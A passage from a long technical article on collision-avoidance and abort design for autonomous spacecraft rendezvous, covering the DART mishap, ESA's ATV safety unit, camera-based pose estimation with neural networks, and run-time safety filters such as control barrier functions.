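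Better preparation could have broken this cycle at several points. The team never installed an available fix for the receiver's known fault. The design was supposed to tolerate velocity errors of up to 2 m/s but failed at a third of that. Shortly before launch, the team lowered the gain K, which made the software rely too heavily on its own predictions, and schedule pressure kept them from testing the change properly. The investigators later showed that the original gain would have stopped the repeated restarts. Preflight simulations could not reveal the problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. Most of the team believed that the software did not use that measurement.

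In orbit, DART's thrusters kept correcting errors that did not exist. Controllers saw that the spacecraft was using far too much propellant but could not intervene.

For the close approach, DART had a laser sensor that measured the direction to reflectors on MUBLCOM. The sensor could also measure distance within 200 m, but the software switched this function on only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 m in radius, located 200 m behind MUBLCOM. A velocity error of 0.6 m/s can shift a position estimate by that radius in 11 seconds. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 m. From then on, it measured MUBLCOM's direction with increasing accuracy but had no accurate measurement of its distance.

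DART's collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it took its data from the same navigation software as the guidance. At contact, DART was closing at 1.5 m/s, but its software had computed that it was 130 m away and retreating at 0.3 m/s.

The activation probably came early enough. If DART was already closing at 1.5 m/s, it still had about 125 m to stop. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 0.009 m/s², about a ninth of what the 12 kg example spacecraft in Dunlap and colleagues' paper can produce. DART failed to avoid the collision because its response depended on a false position and speed.

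Even a correct rule helps little in this situation, as the speed limit from that paper shows. When the rule uses the true distance and speed, a chaser closing steadily at 1.5 m/s breaks the limit 316 m from the target, three and a half minutes before contact. But the figures DART computed at impact are within the limit, which is 0.73 m/s at 130 m.

### Wrong data and missing data

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault, a bad navigation estimate, disabled both the guidance and the abort layer. The investigators found that the fault analysis had concentrated on navigation components failing completely and had ignored components that kept running but performed badly. The second kind of fault is more dangerous for an abort layer. A simple timer can detect when a range sensor stops sending data and start an escape, but if the sensor keeps returning wrong distances that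 look believable, the software needs another source to compare them with.

NASA therefore recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have collision avoidance sensing that is completely independent of their main navigation sensors. The independent sensor also has to be on and connected to the abort layer, whatever the main navigation computes. DART's laser sensor had a mode that could have measured the true distance inside 200 m, but the faulty navigation kept the software from ever switching to it.

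### A spacecraft inside a spacecraft

Europe's ATV took this separation much further. Its main computer was three identical machines that checked one another. This protected against a broken machine but not against a programming mistake, because all three ran the same software. The ATV weighed 20.7 tonnes, had to remain safe after two failures, and would approach an occupied space station. ESA therefore added a separate safety computer, the Monitoring and Safing Unit.

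According to ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006), the unit had its own software, batteries, trajectory sensors and thrusters, and two computers, one on standby. During the approach, the unit compared the ATV's position and the main computer's performance with stored values. If it found a critical fault, it cut off the normal control system, fired the escape burn, and turned the solar panels to the Sun. Controllers in Toulouse and the crew on the station could also start this sequence.

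The two systems shared only their propellant. Even that is a risk, because a guidance fault can use up the propellant needed for an abort. On DART, a navigation fault made the thrusters waste gas for hours. An abort layer that shares a tank with the guidance needs either a reserve that the guidance cannot use or a propellant limit that ends the approach while enough remains for an escape.

The first ATV tested this separation in orbit with an escape burn in March 2008. The vehicle then entered a minimal "survival" mode, and controllers had to bring its normal systems back one by one. ESA acknowledged that a problem in survival mode would have made the spacecraft very difficult to recover. The agency accepted that risk to show the station's other partners that the escape worked.

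### Why a small fixed program can be tested so thoroughly

The safety unit's program had about 15,000 lines of code, compared with roughly half a million in the main computer. ESA kept it small to make it easier to test. The program ran in 100-millisecond cycles, and all its parts used the same data within each cycle, so engineers could repeat any test and get the same sequence of results.

About a dozen specialists worked on the program from 2001 until it qualified in March 2006. They modelled its logic with a mathematical tool, checked the numerical stability of every line, and tested all of it on a computer like the one that would fly. A Danish company, Rovsing, ran its own tests at its own facility, and separate stress tests were designed solely to make the software fail. If the dozen specialists worked full time, they produced about 250 lines each per year. At that rate, the main computer's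 software would have taken 2,000 person-years.

An ESA engineer described the tests as covering all possible conditions, though they cannot have covered every possible sensor value. With a small program, engineers can test every combination of decisions. If an abort program makes ten yes-or-no comparisons in each cycle, there are 1,024 possible combinations of results, and at ten cycles a second, a test computer could run them all in under two minutes. Engineers would also test values just inside, exactly at and just outside every limit, and sequences that check the program's memory of earlier cycles.

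A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights and doesn't break down into decisions like this. Its program can be very short, because it repeats the same multiplications and additions for every input. One test may run every line, so the usual measure of thoroughness, the share of lines that tests have run, is almost meaningless.

A network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 nodes is about the smallest that Hobbs and colleagues report for spacecraft control. In a common design, each node outputs either a weighted sum of its inputs or zero. The pattern of zeros divides the possible inputs into regions, and the network applies a different linear formula in each. A network of this size can have up to 1.3 trillion regions. A trained network usually has far fewer, but engineers did not choose the boundaries and have no specification to check them against.

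Even tests this thorough would not have caught DART's undersized sphere, because the software worked as specified, switching on the range measurement only inside that sphere. Design reviews should have caught the mistake but did not.

### A second source of range and closing speed

According to Lane, the two most discussed of NASA's requirements for visiting vehicles are crew monitoring and a secondary source of range and range rate.

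A second range measurement lets the abort layer test the first. If the two sensors have independent errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of

√(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If two independent sensors have standard errors of 1 m and 3 m, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 3.2 m, so a difference of more than 9.5 m would be rare unless something was wrong. DART's range error at impact was nearly 14 times as large as that. The second sensor can therefore be much less accurate than the first and still reveal a dangerous error, at least while the chaser is far enough away that a few metres don't matter.

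When two sensors disagree, their readings alone are not enough to determine which one is wrong. Guidance that has to continue to the docking port may need a third sensor to resolve the disagreement, but the abort layer can manage with two, provided it has a stored escape burn that is safe whichever reading is correct.

The two sensors should also work in different ways, so that the same conditions don't make both fail. Jena-Optronik, a German manufacturer, makes a laser sensor that sends pulses to reflectors on the station. The distance is ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time a pulse takes to return, so a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 cm. The angle of a moving mirror gives the direction. Lane's chart of sensors also includes relative GPS, radio ranging, video and, on SpaceX's vehicles, a thermal camera. The station's structure can block satellite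 signals at close range, but this does not affect a laser with a clear view of its reflectors.

### What the crew can see and command

Astronauts on the station also checked the ATV's approach. ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* describes their equipment as a video screen and a panel with 16 buttons. They could not see the vehicle directly through a window, so they judged its position from a camera image and an alignment device on its nose. From about 250 m, they used the video to check that it was behaving normally. Controllers in Toulouse needed the astronauts' permission before sending it the last few metres.

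The crew had four commands: HOLD, RETREAT, ESCAPE and ABORT. Beyond 20 m, their main task was to report problems to the ground, because controllers had more data and there was still time to use it. Within 20 m, they could send ESCAPE if the ATV left its corridor or its safety system developed a problem. ABORT had the same effect but used independent hardware and software, in case the main computers had failed.

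In *NASA Mission Operations Directorate Preparations for the COTS Visiting Vehicles*, Shull and Peek describe similar arrangements for the Dragon and Cygnus cargo ships. The crew does not fly them but can send an abort command. A display overlays the permitted corridor on live video of the vehicle and shows its range and closing speed at the edges.

The picture on such a screen is a better check than the numbers if the numbers come from the chaser's own navigation, because they then repeat its errors. When DART hit its target, its telemetry showed it 130 m away and retreating, but a camera on the target would have shown it filling the view. Extra observers on the ground don't solve this problem if they look at the same data, as Houston and the company operating the spacecraft do when they share telemetry monitoring under NASA's crew requirements. Independent calculation adds more, and Lane's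 list of control-room positions includes a Houston controller who separately calculates burns for some visiting vehicles.

Crew monitoring also takes practice. Before each cargo ship's first flight, NASA and the company planned up to nine joint simulations of six to eight hours each, and about half of them rehearsed the approach. A dead satellite has no crew to monitor the approach, so the chaser has to carry all the independent sensors.

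### How a camera measures distance

Many servicing and debris-removal missions have to approach targets that have no reflectors or radio link. Designers like cameras for these missions because they are light and use little power. Software then has to work out the target's pose (its position and orientation relative to the chaser) from a flat image.

Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, use a three-step method:

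1. Software crops the image around the target.
2. A neural network finds a set of known points on it, such as corners and antenna tips. For each point, the network produces a map of how likely the point is to be at each place in the image.
3. A conventional geometric solver finds the position and orientation at which a 3D model of the target would put those points where the network found them.

Distance comes from apparent size. If two points are a distance L apart on the target and s pixels apart in the image, and the camera faces them squarely, the range is

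r = fL/s

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The range error therefore grows with the square of the distance. For example, a satellite 1 m wide might span 200 pixels at 5 m, 100 pixels at 10 m and 20 pixels at 50 m. An error of one pixel in its width changes the range by 2.5 cm, 10 cm and 2.5 m respectively. The formula also depends on L, so if the target's 3D model is 5% too large, every range will be 5% too long.

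Closing speed is harder to measure than range because it comes from the difference between two range readings. Readings taken one second apart, each with an independent error of 2.5 cm, give a speed error of about 3.5 cm/s. This is too large for a docking that allows contact speeds of only 5 to 10 cm/s. Averaging over several seconds reduces the error but delays the abort.

### Errors from lighting and synthetic training images

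Space has no air to scatter sunlight, so shadows are black while metal in direct sun can be too bright for the camera. Networks also need many training images with exactly known poses, which are hard to collect in orbit, so developers mostly train them on computer-generated images. The networks are then less accurate on real ones.

Researchers measure this loss with SPEED+, a public collection of about 60,000 synthetic images and 9,531 photographs of a mock-up satellite in a laboratory. One set of photographs imitates soft light reflected from the Earth, and the other direct sunlight. Church and Nikolian trained their networks only on synthetic images. Their best system combined three networks of 840 million parameters, each processing every photograph at four rotations. At distances of 2.5 to 9.6 m, its median position error was 2.5 cm in soft light and 3.4 cm in direct light.

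These figures are impressive, but the team got them using ideal crops taken from the known answers. A real mission would have to find the target in the image first and could fail at that step. *GAP-GDRNet* (2026), which describes another pose network, makes no claim about real spacecraft because it did not test the network on real photographs of them.

For an abort layer, the median error matters less than the worst cases. Church and Nikolian's system failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, or 0.14%. Many of these failures were flips, in which the network confused one side of the nearly symmetrical satellite with the other. The photographs it failed on were often almost black or full of glare. At one image a second, that rate means two or three bad estimates in a half-hour approach. They might well come one after another, because the lighting that causes them can last for minutes. In that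 case, a persistence count would not filter them out.

Larger networks made fewer such mistakes. A 22-million-parameter network in the same study estimated a flipped orientation for the satellite in 1.5% of soft-light images and 2.1% of direct-light images. These more accurate networks are even less suited to line-by-line checking.

### Detecting a bad estimate

The simplest check is whether the answer is physically possible. In a few of Church and Nikolian's test configurations, one photograph produced a position error of 500 m or more, and a limit on range would reject that estimate. But the limit would catch only one flip in each set of photographs, because the others gave believable distances. A flip has little effect on a rule based on range alone, but it can cause serious errors in one that depends on the target's orientation, such as a corridor limit.

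Software can also compare each estimate with the motion predicted from previous estimates and thruster commands. This catches sudden jumps, since a spacecraft cannot change speed faster than its thrusters allow, but it can miss a slowly growing error. The response to a failed check also matters. DART's navigation software detected a disagreement between its estimate and its measurements about 20 times an hour, and each time it restarted from the receiver that was causing the disagreement. An abort rule that counted the restarts could have ended the mission safely before the close approach.

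The network's own confidence can also help detect flips. In Church and Nikolian's tests, confidence was usually much lower on flipped images. Discarding the least confident 2% of images removed every flip from a single 840-million-parameter network, while doing the same for a 300-million-parameter network required discarding 10%. The team chose these cut-offs after seeing the answers, so a cut-off set before flight would probably do less well.

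Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, tested a method that puts a stated probability on its error bounds. For each of n calibration images with known answers, the software calculates a score

s = the largest value of p_k × |y_k − q_k| over all the points k

where q_k is where the network placed point k, y_k is where it really was, and p_k is the network's confidence. The score is high when the network is confidently wrong. To include the true pose at least 90% of the time, the software sorts the scores and takes the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as a threshold τ. For a new image, it draws a circle of radius τ/p_k around each predicted point. It accepts only poses that put every point inside its circle. If no pose fits, it reports that the estimate is unreliable.

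The 90% guarantee requires the calibration images to be statistically similar to the images taken in flight. Calibrating on synthetic images and testing on the SPEED+ photographs breaks that condition. Chenni and colleagues also tried calibrating on synthetic images that a second type of network had altered to look like the photographs.

| Lighting and calibration images | True pose within bounds | Flagged as unreliable | Wrong without warning |
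|---|---|---|---|
| Soft light, synthetic | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Soft light, altered | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Direct light, synthetic | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Direct light, altered | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

The last column matters most for safety. With a target of 70% instead of 90%, up to 43.5% of images produced a wrong result without warning under synthetic calibration, compared with at most 3.3% with the altered images. The altered images lost this advantage at a target of 95%, which they narrowly missed and synthetic calibration met.

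The wider bounds also increased the median position error in soft light, from 2.6 cm to 11.8 cm at the 90% target, because the software averages poses from within the larger circles. A rate of 2.9% still means about 52 images in half an hour at one image a second. Chenni and colleagues state that their results do not guarantee the same performance for other targets or lighting. Their altering network also learned from photographs taken under the same conditions as the test, whereas a mission to an old rocket stage may have few suitable photographs before it arrives.

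A monitor can also look for scenes unlike the training data instead of bounding the error. Eddy and colleagues used their world model's uncertainty this way, and suggest that a future version could make the approach less aggressive as the uncertainty rises. This would give the chaser more time before an abort became necessary. But the monitor measures how unfamiliar a scene is rather than the distance to the target, and a familiar-looking image can still produce a wrong range.

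### When both layers use the same camera

All these checks examine a camera's output, so none replaces a second source of range measurements. If the guidance and the abort layer use the same camera, glare can blind both, and a wrong focal length will distort both distance estimates.

If the camera freezes and keeps delivering the same image, the computed range stays constant and the computed closing speed is zero, so neither value crosses its limit. Meanwhile, a chaser approaching at 10 cm/s moves a metre closer every ten seconds. A time stamp on each image would catch this particular fault only if the camera creates the stamp, because a stamp added by the computer when the image arrives would make the frozen picture look new each time.

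Giving the abort layer a different neural network helps less than one might expect, because different networks can fail on the same images. Church and Nikolian trained their largest network three times from different random starting points, and one photograph in each lighting set caused all three versions to fail. Their 300-million-parameter network and the much smaller one also failed on some of the same images. A simple program that measured only the target's apparent width would be more likely to catch a network's mistakes, but it would have nothing to measure in a completely black image.

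A thermal camera offers more protection because it detects heat radiation and does not need sunlight. A laser provides its own light. In a set of ESA design principles, Wolahan (2018) calls for navigation relative to the target to work in any lighting. An ordinary camera without a lamp cannot meet that requirement in the Earth's shadow.

If a mission has to rely on one camera, the abort layer should abort when the image is missing, stale or unreliable. It can then fire a stored burn that needs only a rough estimate of attitude and position. This handles the loss of the camera reasonably well but does not protect against a camera that gives wrong data without warning, so the chaser should stay on passively safe paths for as much of the approach as possible.

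### The cost on a small spacecraft

A full second sensor is easy to justify on a large vehicle. Church and Nikolian cite a laser sensor that weighs 12.4 to 15.3 kg, uses about 71 W and can work without reflectors on the target. It would add less than 0.1% to the mass of the ATV and about 3% to that of the 500 kg servicing spacecraft in the CORTEX simulations. But it would weigh more than the 12 kg spacecraft that Dunlap and colleagues use as their example.

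Cameras are light, but they save less power if a large network has to interpret their images. Church and Nikolian ran one 840-million-parameter network on a small computer from a product family that flew in orbit in 2026. Each image took 134 milliseconds at 32 W, or 420 milliseconds at 11 W. Even the faster time is longer than one cycle of the ATV's safety unit. Running the best system's three networks and four rotations would take about 1.5 seconds.

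Kruger, Guffanti and colleagues, in *Adaptive End-to-End Architecture for Autonomous Spacecraft Navigation and Control During Rendezvous*, describe a sensor kit for spacecraft with little mass or power to spare. It combines a visible-light camera, an infrared camera, satellite navigation and a radio link to cooperative spacecraft, with an optional laser rangefinder. This variety makes the kit less vulnerable to the failure of any one sensor. But its software merges their data into one estimate that both the control and safety modules use, so an error in the merging could mislead both, as on DART. Sending one sensor's raw readings directly to a separate abort computer would remove the dependence on that estimate without adding another instrument, provided that sensor could measure range by itself.

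A single-beam rangefinder could be enough for many small spacecraft, because the abort layer needs distance and closing speed, not a detailed 3D image. The rangefinder has to point at the target, and its reading may jump when the beam moves from the satellite's body to a solar panel. Engineers would have to allow for the target's size when setting the abort limits, which would cause some good approaches to be aborted.

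Operators of small spacecraft can reasonably object to paying for ATV-style separation when no crew is at risk. In *Safety in GNC systems design for In-Orbit Servicing during close proximity operations*, Comellini, Casu and colleagues (2023) think design rules inherited from crewed flights are probably too strict for servicing missions. They still require the chaser to be able to abort after any single failure, and its navigation to cope with sensors that perform badly. A collision between two uncrewed satellites can also create debris that threatens other satellites. It makes sense to drop the duplicate batteries and thrusters before the independent range measurement, because DART hit its target even though its thrusters worked.

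A radio receiver for ground commands is another inexpensive safeguard. DART's controllers noticed the navigation trouble before the close approach began, and could have called off the approach if they had had a command link. A receiver can't replace an onboard abort, however, because ground stations may be out of reach when the chaser is closest to the target.

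## Filters that correct unsafe commands without ending the approach

A run-time filter sits between the guidance and the thrusters. It passes safe commands unchanged and changes or replaces unsafe ones while the approach continues, which can avoid an abort over a small mistake. For example, if learned guidance commands slightly too much forward thrust 100 m from the target, aborting may delay docking by a day, even though a weaker command would have been enough to keep the chaser safe.

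The best-known filter of this kind is the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on fighter jets. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a student pilot passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed only the jet's motion and a recovery manoeuvre, not a model of the pilot.

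### Allowed states and safe states

A state is allowed if it breaks no limit at present. It is safe if the available thrust can also keep the chaser within every limit from then on. The safe set is therefore usually smaller than the allowed set. For a chaser heading straight for an obstacle at distance d, with braking acceleration a, the safe states are those with

v ≤ √(2ad)

The 500 kg spacecraft in the CORTEX simulations brakes at 2.4 mm/s², so its highest safe speed 10 m from an obstacle is 0.22 m/s. At 0.25 m/s it cannot stop in time, and a collision is already inevitable.

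Safe sets are rarely this easy to write down. With six position and velocity values, attitude, several limits and orbital motion, the boundary may have no usable formula. Engineers can use a smaller set that they can prove safe, but the filter will then block some harmless commands.

### Two choices that give four kinds of filter

The filter can check a state explicitly or implicitly. An explicit filter uses a formula, h, to calculate the state's margin to the boundary of the safe set, where h is positive inside the set and zero on the boundary. An implicit filter, which has no such formula, simulates a backup manoeuvre from the state and checks that the chaser would stay within every limit until it reached a known refuge, such as a closed ellipse around the target.

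Explicit checks are quick in flight, but engineers have to find the safe set beforehand. Implicit checks move that work on board and depend on an accurate prediction, but prediction errors grow with the length of the simulated manoeuvre. The simulation tests only a finite number of points, so engineers need a margin to cover the path between them.

The second choice is what to do about an unsafe command. A switching filter replaces it entirely:

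u = u_des if one more step with u_des leaves the chaser in the safe set

u = u_b otherwise

Here u_des is the command from the guidance and u_b is the command from the backup controller. Auto GCAS is an implicit switching filter because it predicts its own recovery manoeuvre and takes over when the predicted path comes too close to the ground. An optimising filter instead looks for the safe command closest to u_des.

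### Deriving the smallest correction

The chaser stays in the safe set if h never becomes negative. It is enough in theory to require dh/dt ≥ 0 whenever h = 0, so that the margin stops shrinking at the boundary. Flight software works in steps, however, and could jump over the boundary between two of them. The usual remedy is to apply a weaker condition everywhere inside the set:

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

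The margin h may shrink no faster than α(h), which is zero at the boundary, where h = 0, and rises with h. The margin can therefore shrink quickly far from the boundary but cannot shrink at the boundary itself. With α(h) = γh, the margin can fall no faster than e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. Engineers call h a control barrier function if, at every point in the safe set, some available command satisfies this limit.

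For a spacecraft, dh/dt depends linearly on the thrust acceleration u, so the condition has the form a·u + b ≥ 0. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_des|² subject to a·u + b ≥ 0

If u_des already meets the condition, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the nearest acceptable command lies straight across the boundary:

u = u_des − a(a·u_des + b)/|a|²

With several limits or a cap on thrust, the filter needs a quadratic-program solver, a standard routine for problems of this form.

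The speed limit from Dunlap and colleagues' paper shows how this works. The margin is the permitted speed minus the actual speed, h = ν0 + ν1·r − v. Suppose the chaser is 100 m behind the target on the same orbit and closing at 0.60 m/s. The limit there is 0.6108 m/s, which leaves h = 0.0108 m/s. The guidance commands a forward acceleration of 0.020 m/s², plus 0.0012 m/s² downwards to cancel the Coriolis term. With γ = 0.1 per second, the calculation runs as follows:

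1. The distance is shrinking at 0.60 m/s, so the permitted speed falls by 0.0041 × 0.60 = 0.0025 m/s every second.
2. The forward acceleration f raises the actual speed, so dh/dt = −0.0025 − f.
3. The condition becomes −0.0025 − f + 0.1 × 0.0108 ≥ 0, or f ≤ −0.0014 m/s².

The filter therefore turns the forward push into braking at 1.4 mm/s², which takes 0.017 N on this 12 kg spacecraft. It leaves the downward command unchanged because it has no effect on the speed at this moment. At 0.35 m/s, the filter would allow the same forward command.

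The value of γ determines how early the filter intervenes. With γ = 1, it would still permit a forward acceleration of 0.0083 m/s², which would use up the whole margin in a one-second step. A lower value makes the correction earlier and gentler, but interferes with more harmless commands. For Auto GCAS, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not annoy an alert pilot.

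Distance limits need one more step. Thrust changes speed directly but changes position only through speed, so it doesn't appear in the first derivative of a distance margin. One solution is to subtract the braking distance. If h is the distance left before the keep-out zone and the chaser is closing at v, the filter uses

H = h − v²/2a

and applies the barrier condition to H. The chaser then has to start braking while it still has room to stop.

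### Four filters on one docking problem

In 2021, Dunlap and colleagues tested all four kinds of filter on the same simulated docking. They started the chaser 9.85 km from the target and deliberately used an aggressive controller that ignored the speed limits. The chaser broke the limits without a filter, but each of the four filters kept it within them. The computing times are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest filter.

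| Filter | How it checks safety | What it does with an unsafe command | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Formula | Replaces it | 1.00 |
| Explicit optimising | Formula | Makes the smallest correction | 3.25 |
| Implicit switching | Simulated backup manoeuvre | Replaces it | 11.31 |
| Implicit optimising | Simulated backup manoeuvre | Makes the smallest correction | 13.33 |

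Simulating the backup manoeuvre takes most of the computation. The implicit optimising filter must also calculate how a small change in the current command would shift every later point on that manoeuvre.

The implicit switching filter also chattered, meaning that it switched rapidly back and forth between the guidance and the backup controller. In the worked example, suppose the backup is full braking at 0.083 m/s². After one second of braking, the chaser has slowed to 0.52 m/s and the filter returns control to the guidance. The guidance accelerates for four seconds, the filter brakes for one, and the cycle repeats. Two minutes of this would use about 4 m/s of velocity change, as much as the ATV's two emergency departure burns combined. The explicit switching filter avoided chattering, probably because its backup command only brought the chaser exactly to the limit.

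Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit filters wherever engineers can define the safe set, switching filters where computing power is scarce, and optimising filters where it is not. Their example suits explicit filters unusually well because its speed limits form a safe set on their own, and it has no keep-out zone or approach corridor. The implicit filters simulated only five seconds ahead, but this spacecraft needs two minutes to stop from its top speed of 10 m/s on one axis. If the limits did not already form a safe set, a five-second simulation would not show that the chaser could reach its refuge.

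### When control returns to the guidance

All four filters are unlatched, meaning they release control as soon as the guidance's command is safe again. A latched system keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a person's approval. Auto GCAS latches briefly, until the jet's path is clear of the ground, whereas a docking abort stays latched until the chaser has permission to try again.

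Latching also separates the steps in Dunlap and colleagues' plans A to D. Plan A is the guidance, and Plan B is an unlatched filter behind it that may intervene many times in one approach. Plan C is latched and takes the chaser to a parking ellipse. It takes over if Plan B proves insufficient, if a fault undermines Plan B's safety assurance, or if an operator wants to pause and investigate. Plan D, the last resort, is also latched and might point the solar panels at the Sun and the antenna at the Earth. Pointing at the Sun does not prevent a collision, so near a target Plan D is adequate only if the chaser is already on a path that misses it.

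An unlatched filter suits guidance that is basically sound and occasionally exceeds a limit. If the guidance is broken, the filter may correct it hundreds of times and waste fuel each time. In that case, a simple count of corrections could trigger Plan C.

### Hand-written filters around learned guidance

Recent filters handle the zones that the 2021 comparison left out. Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, pass the output of a neural network with four layers of 256 nodes through a barrier filter. The network imitates a predictive controller, and engineers wrote the filter's equations by hand. In simulation, the chaser had to fly around a keep-out zone with a 10 m radius and then enter a corridor with a 3° half-angle. The corridor's radius is only 12 cm at the final decision point, 2.3 m from the target.

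The team compared five controllers. The network trained by plain imitation left the corridor and failed to settle at the decision points. A network with the filter, also trained with a penalty for violations, stayed within the limits and settled. A classical controller with the same filter was safe too, but it moved along the boundary of the safe set, with constant corrections and a chattering command. Optimising filters therefore give smooth control only if the underlying guidance roughly respects the limits.

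A third controller enforced the keep-out zone by position alone, without the braking term, and reached a point where no command could satisfy both the zone and the thrust limit. The expert controller the network copied handled this correctly but took up to 125 milliseconds per command, longer than the 100 milliseconds available. The network and filter together needed at most 33 milliseconds on a small commercial microcontroller.

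The filter in this design has no learned components, and its proof applies to the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations with the assumed thrust limit. Meinert and colleagues tested the filter in a more detailed simulator with orbital disturbances. The results are useful evidence, but the proof does not cover those disturbances.

In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, a related team (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) later addressed the capture of a tumbling satellite with a robotic arm. They use separate filters for position, attitude and the arm. The position filter runs first and passes its corrected command to the attitude filter, and both commands then go to the arm's filter, so each filter can allow for earlier corrections. This arrangement suits large missions, in which different companies often build the separate parts.

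In 100 simulated captures, with the target turning at up to 0.15 radians (8.6°) per second, the chaser stayed within its corridor and kept the target within its pointing cone. The filters together took 1.59 milliseconds on average and at most 3.75. The tests used predictive controllers rather than learned guidance, with the controllers' limits switched off so that the filters had to provide the safety. The mathematics assumes that each filter has exact values for the commands before it, and it includes no margin for unknown disturbances. It also leaves out the arm's push on the spacecraft. That push was small enough in the simulations, but the filters have no term to correct a larger one.

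Two other designs give the filter a less central place. In *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026), it is an optional last defence behind a predictive controller that already includes the limits. Because the other spacecraft can manoeuvre, the filter relies on an estimate of that spacecraft's acceleration. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a language-model agent improves a docking network through repeated experiments and is also allowed to edit the barrier filter. The filter's equations contain no neural network, but engineers could treat it as an independent safeguard only after freezing and checking the agent's final version.

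Outside spaceflight, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies barrier-function filters to the VISTA F-16, a research jet. None of the docking filters described here has flown.

### Governors that move the goal

A reference governor changes the goal that the guidance or controller receives, rather than the thrust command it outputs. This is useful when engineers have no access to the thrust commands, for instance because another company supplied the controller.

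For rendezvous, the time shift governor has the chaser steer toward a virtual target, which is the real target at an earlier or later time on its orbit. In low Earth orbit, where spacecraft move at about 7.5 km/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds puts the virtual target roughly 750 m behind the real one. The governor searches for the smallest shift that keeps the predicted path within every limit, and reduces the shift to zero as the chaser catches up. *Time Shift Governor for Constrained Control of Spacecraft Orbit and Attitude* (2024) tests each proposed shift by simulating the full motion over a fixed period, and the governor rejects the shift if the simulated motion breaks a limit at any point.

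The simulations take time, so researchers have tried to replace parts of the work with neural networks. *Constrained Control for Autonomous Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2024) adds a learned predictive model. *CIKAN* (2024) trains a network to approximate the governor's choice of shift directly, which puts learning inside the safety layer itself. The original controller still keeps the motion stable, but *CIKAN* acknowledges that the approximation can weaken the enforcement of limits, and leaves the conditions for a guarantee to future research. Checking the network's proposed shift with an ordinary simulation would restore much of the protection and still avoid a search through many candidates.

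Hobbs and colleagues note in their 2026 framework that, even when no learning is involved, a governor that works only on waypoints cannot directly enforce limits on torque or velocity and tends to intervene more often than necessary.

### A safe set stored in a neural network

A filter keeps the chaser away from danger but doesn't ensure that it docks. A reach-avoid set covers both, since it contains the states from which the chaser can reach the docking position within a fixed time without hitting anything. The classical method calculates this set on a grid, which is impossible for a full docking problem because 13 values for position, velocity, attitude and rotation, with 51 grid points for each, would require about 10²² points.

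In *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems*, Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to approximate the set instead. The network outputs a value V that should be zero or less inside the set and positive outside. Training penalised outputs that violated the equation the true V obeys or were inconsistent with example paths from a predictive controller. In flight, the thrusters would fire in whichever direction reduces V fastest. A second trained network provides the safety filter, which overrides the command when the chaser gets too close to a state from which it could not avoid the target.

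Of 10,000 simulated approaches, 98.88% docked, 0.58% collided and 0.54% ran out of time. The method did far better than the alternatives in the paper. A standard predictive controller, for example, never docked in 500 attempts and collided in 27% of them. But 58 collisions in 10,000 approaches would be far too many for a space station. Some may have been unavoidable, because the random starting states could start the chaser too close and moving too fast to stop, and the paper does not report those collisions separately.

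A simpler version with six values allowed a comparison with the grid method. The network recovered 81% of the true set and wrongly included 0.15% of the states outside it. The wrongly included states matter more for safety than the missed ones, because the software would treat them as safe starting points for docking. Thorup and colleagues add that the grid has its own errors near the docking port, so some of these mistakes may not be real.

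This safety layer now includes trained networks. The underlying theory would guarantee collision-free docking if V were exact, but nobody has proved how closely the networks approximate it. The calculation also assumes no disturbances and a target that isn't tumbling. The team plans to address both limitations and try formal verification of the networks. For now, the networks are better suited to the guidance layer, with a hand-written filter and fixed abort rules below them.

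### When the assumptions are wrong

In this literature, "guaranteed" means guaranteed within a mathematical model. A filter that uses the same navigation estimate as the guidance is as vulnerable to errors in that estimate as DART's collision avoidance system was. If the estimate puts the chaser at 130 m when it is actually at 100 m, the filter in the worked example will permit a speed 20% too high.

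Weak thrusters are less dangerous in this example because the filter corrects itself over time. If they deliver half the commanded force and the guidance keeps commanding forward thrust, the chaser will cross the speed limit. Then h becomes negative, the condition requires stronger braking, and the excess speed settles at about 2.5 cm/s. That excess is tolerable at 100 m, but at contact it would be a quarter of the highest speed in the docking standard.

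Engineers can strengthen the guarantee by making the filter satisfy its condition under the worst disturbance they expect. If unmodelled forces could accelerate the chaser forwards by up to 1 mm/s², the filter in the worked example has to brake at 2.4 mm/s² instead of 1.4. Hobbs and colleagues' 2022 tutorial shows that the optimisation stays manageable if the possible disturbances form a shape with flat faces, because the filter then needs to check only the shape's corners. The guarantee still does not cover disturbances larger than assumed or unanticipated range sensor failures.

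### Limits that contradict each other

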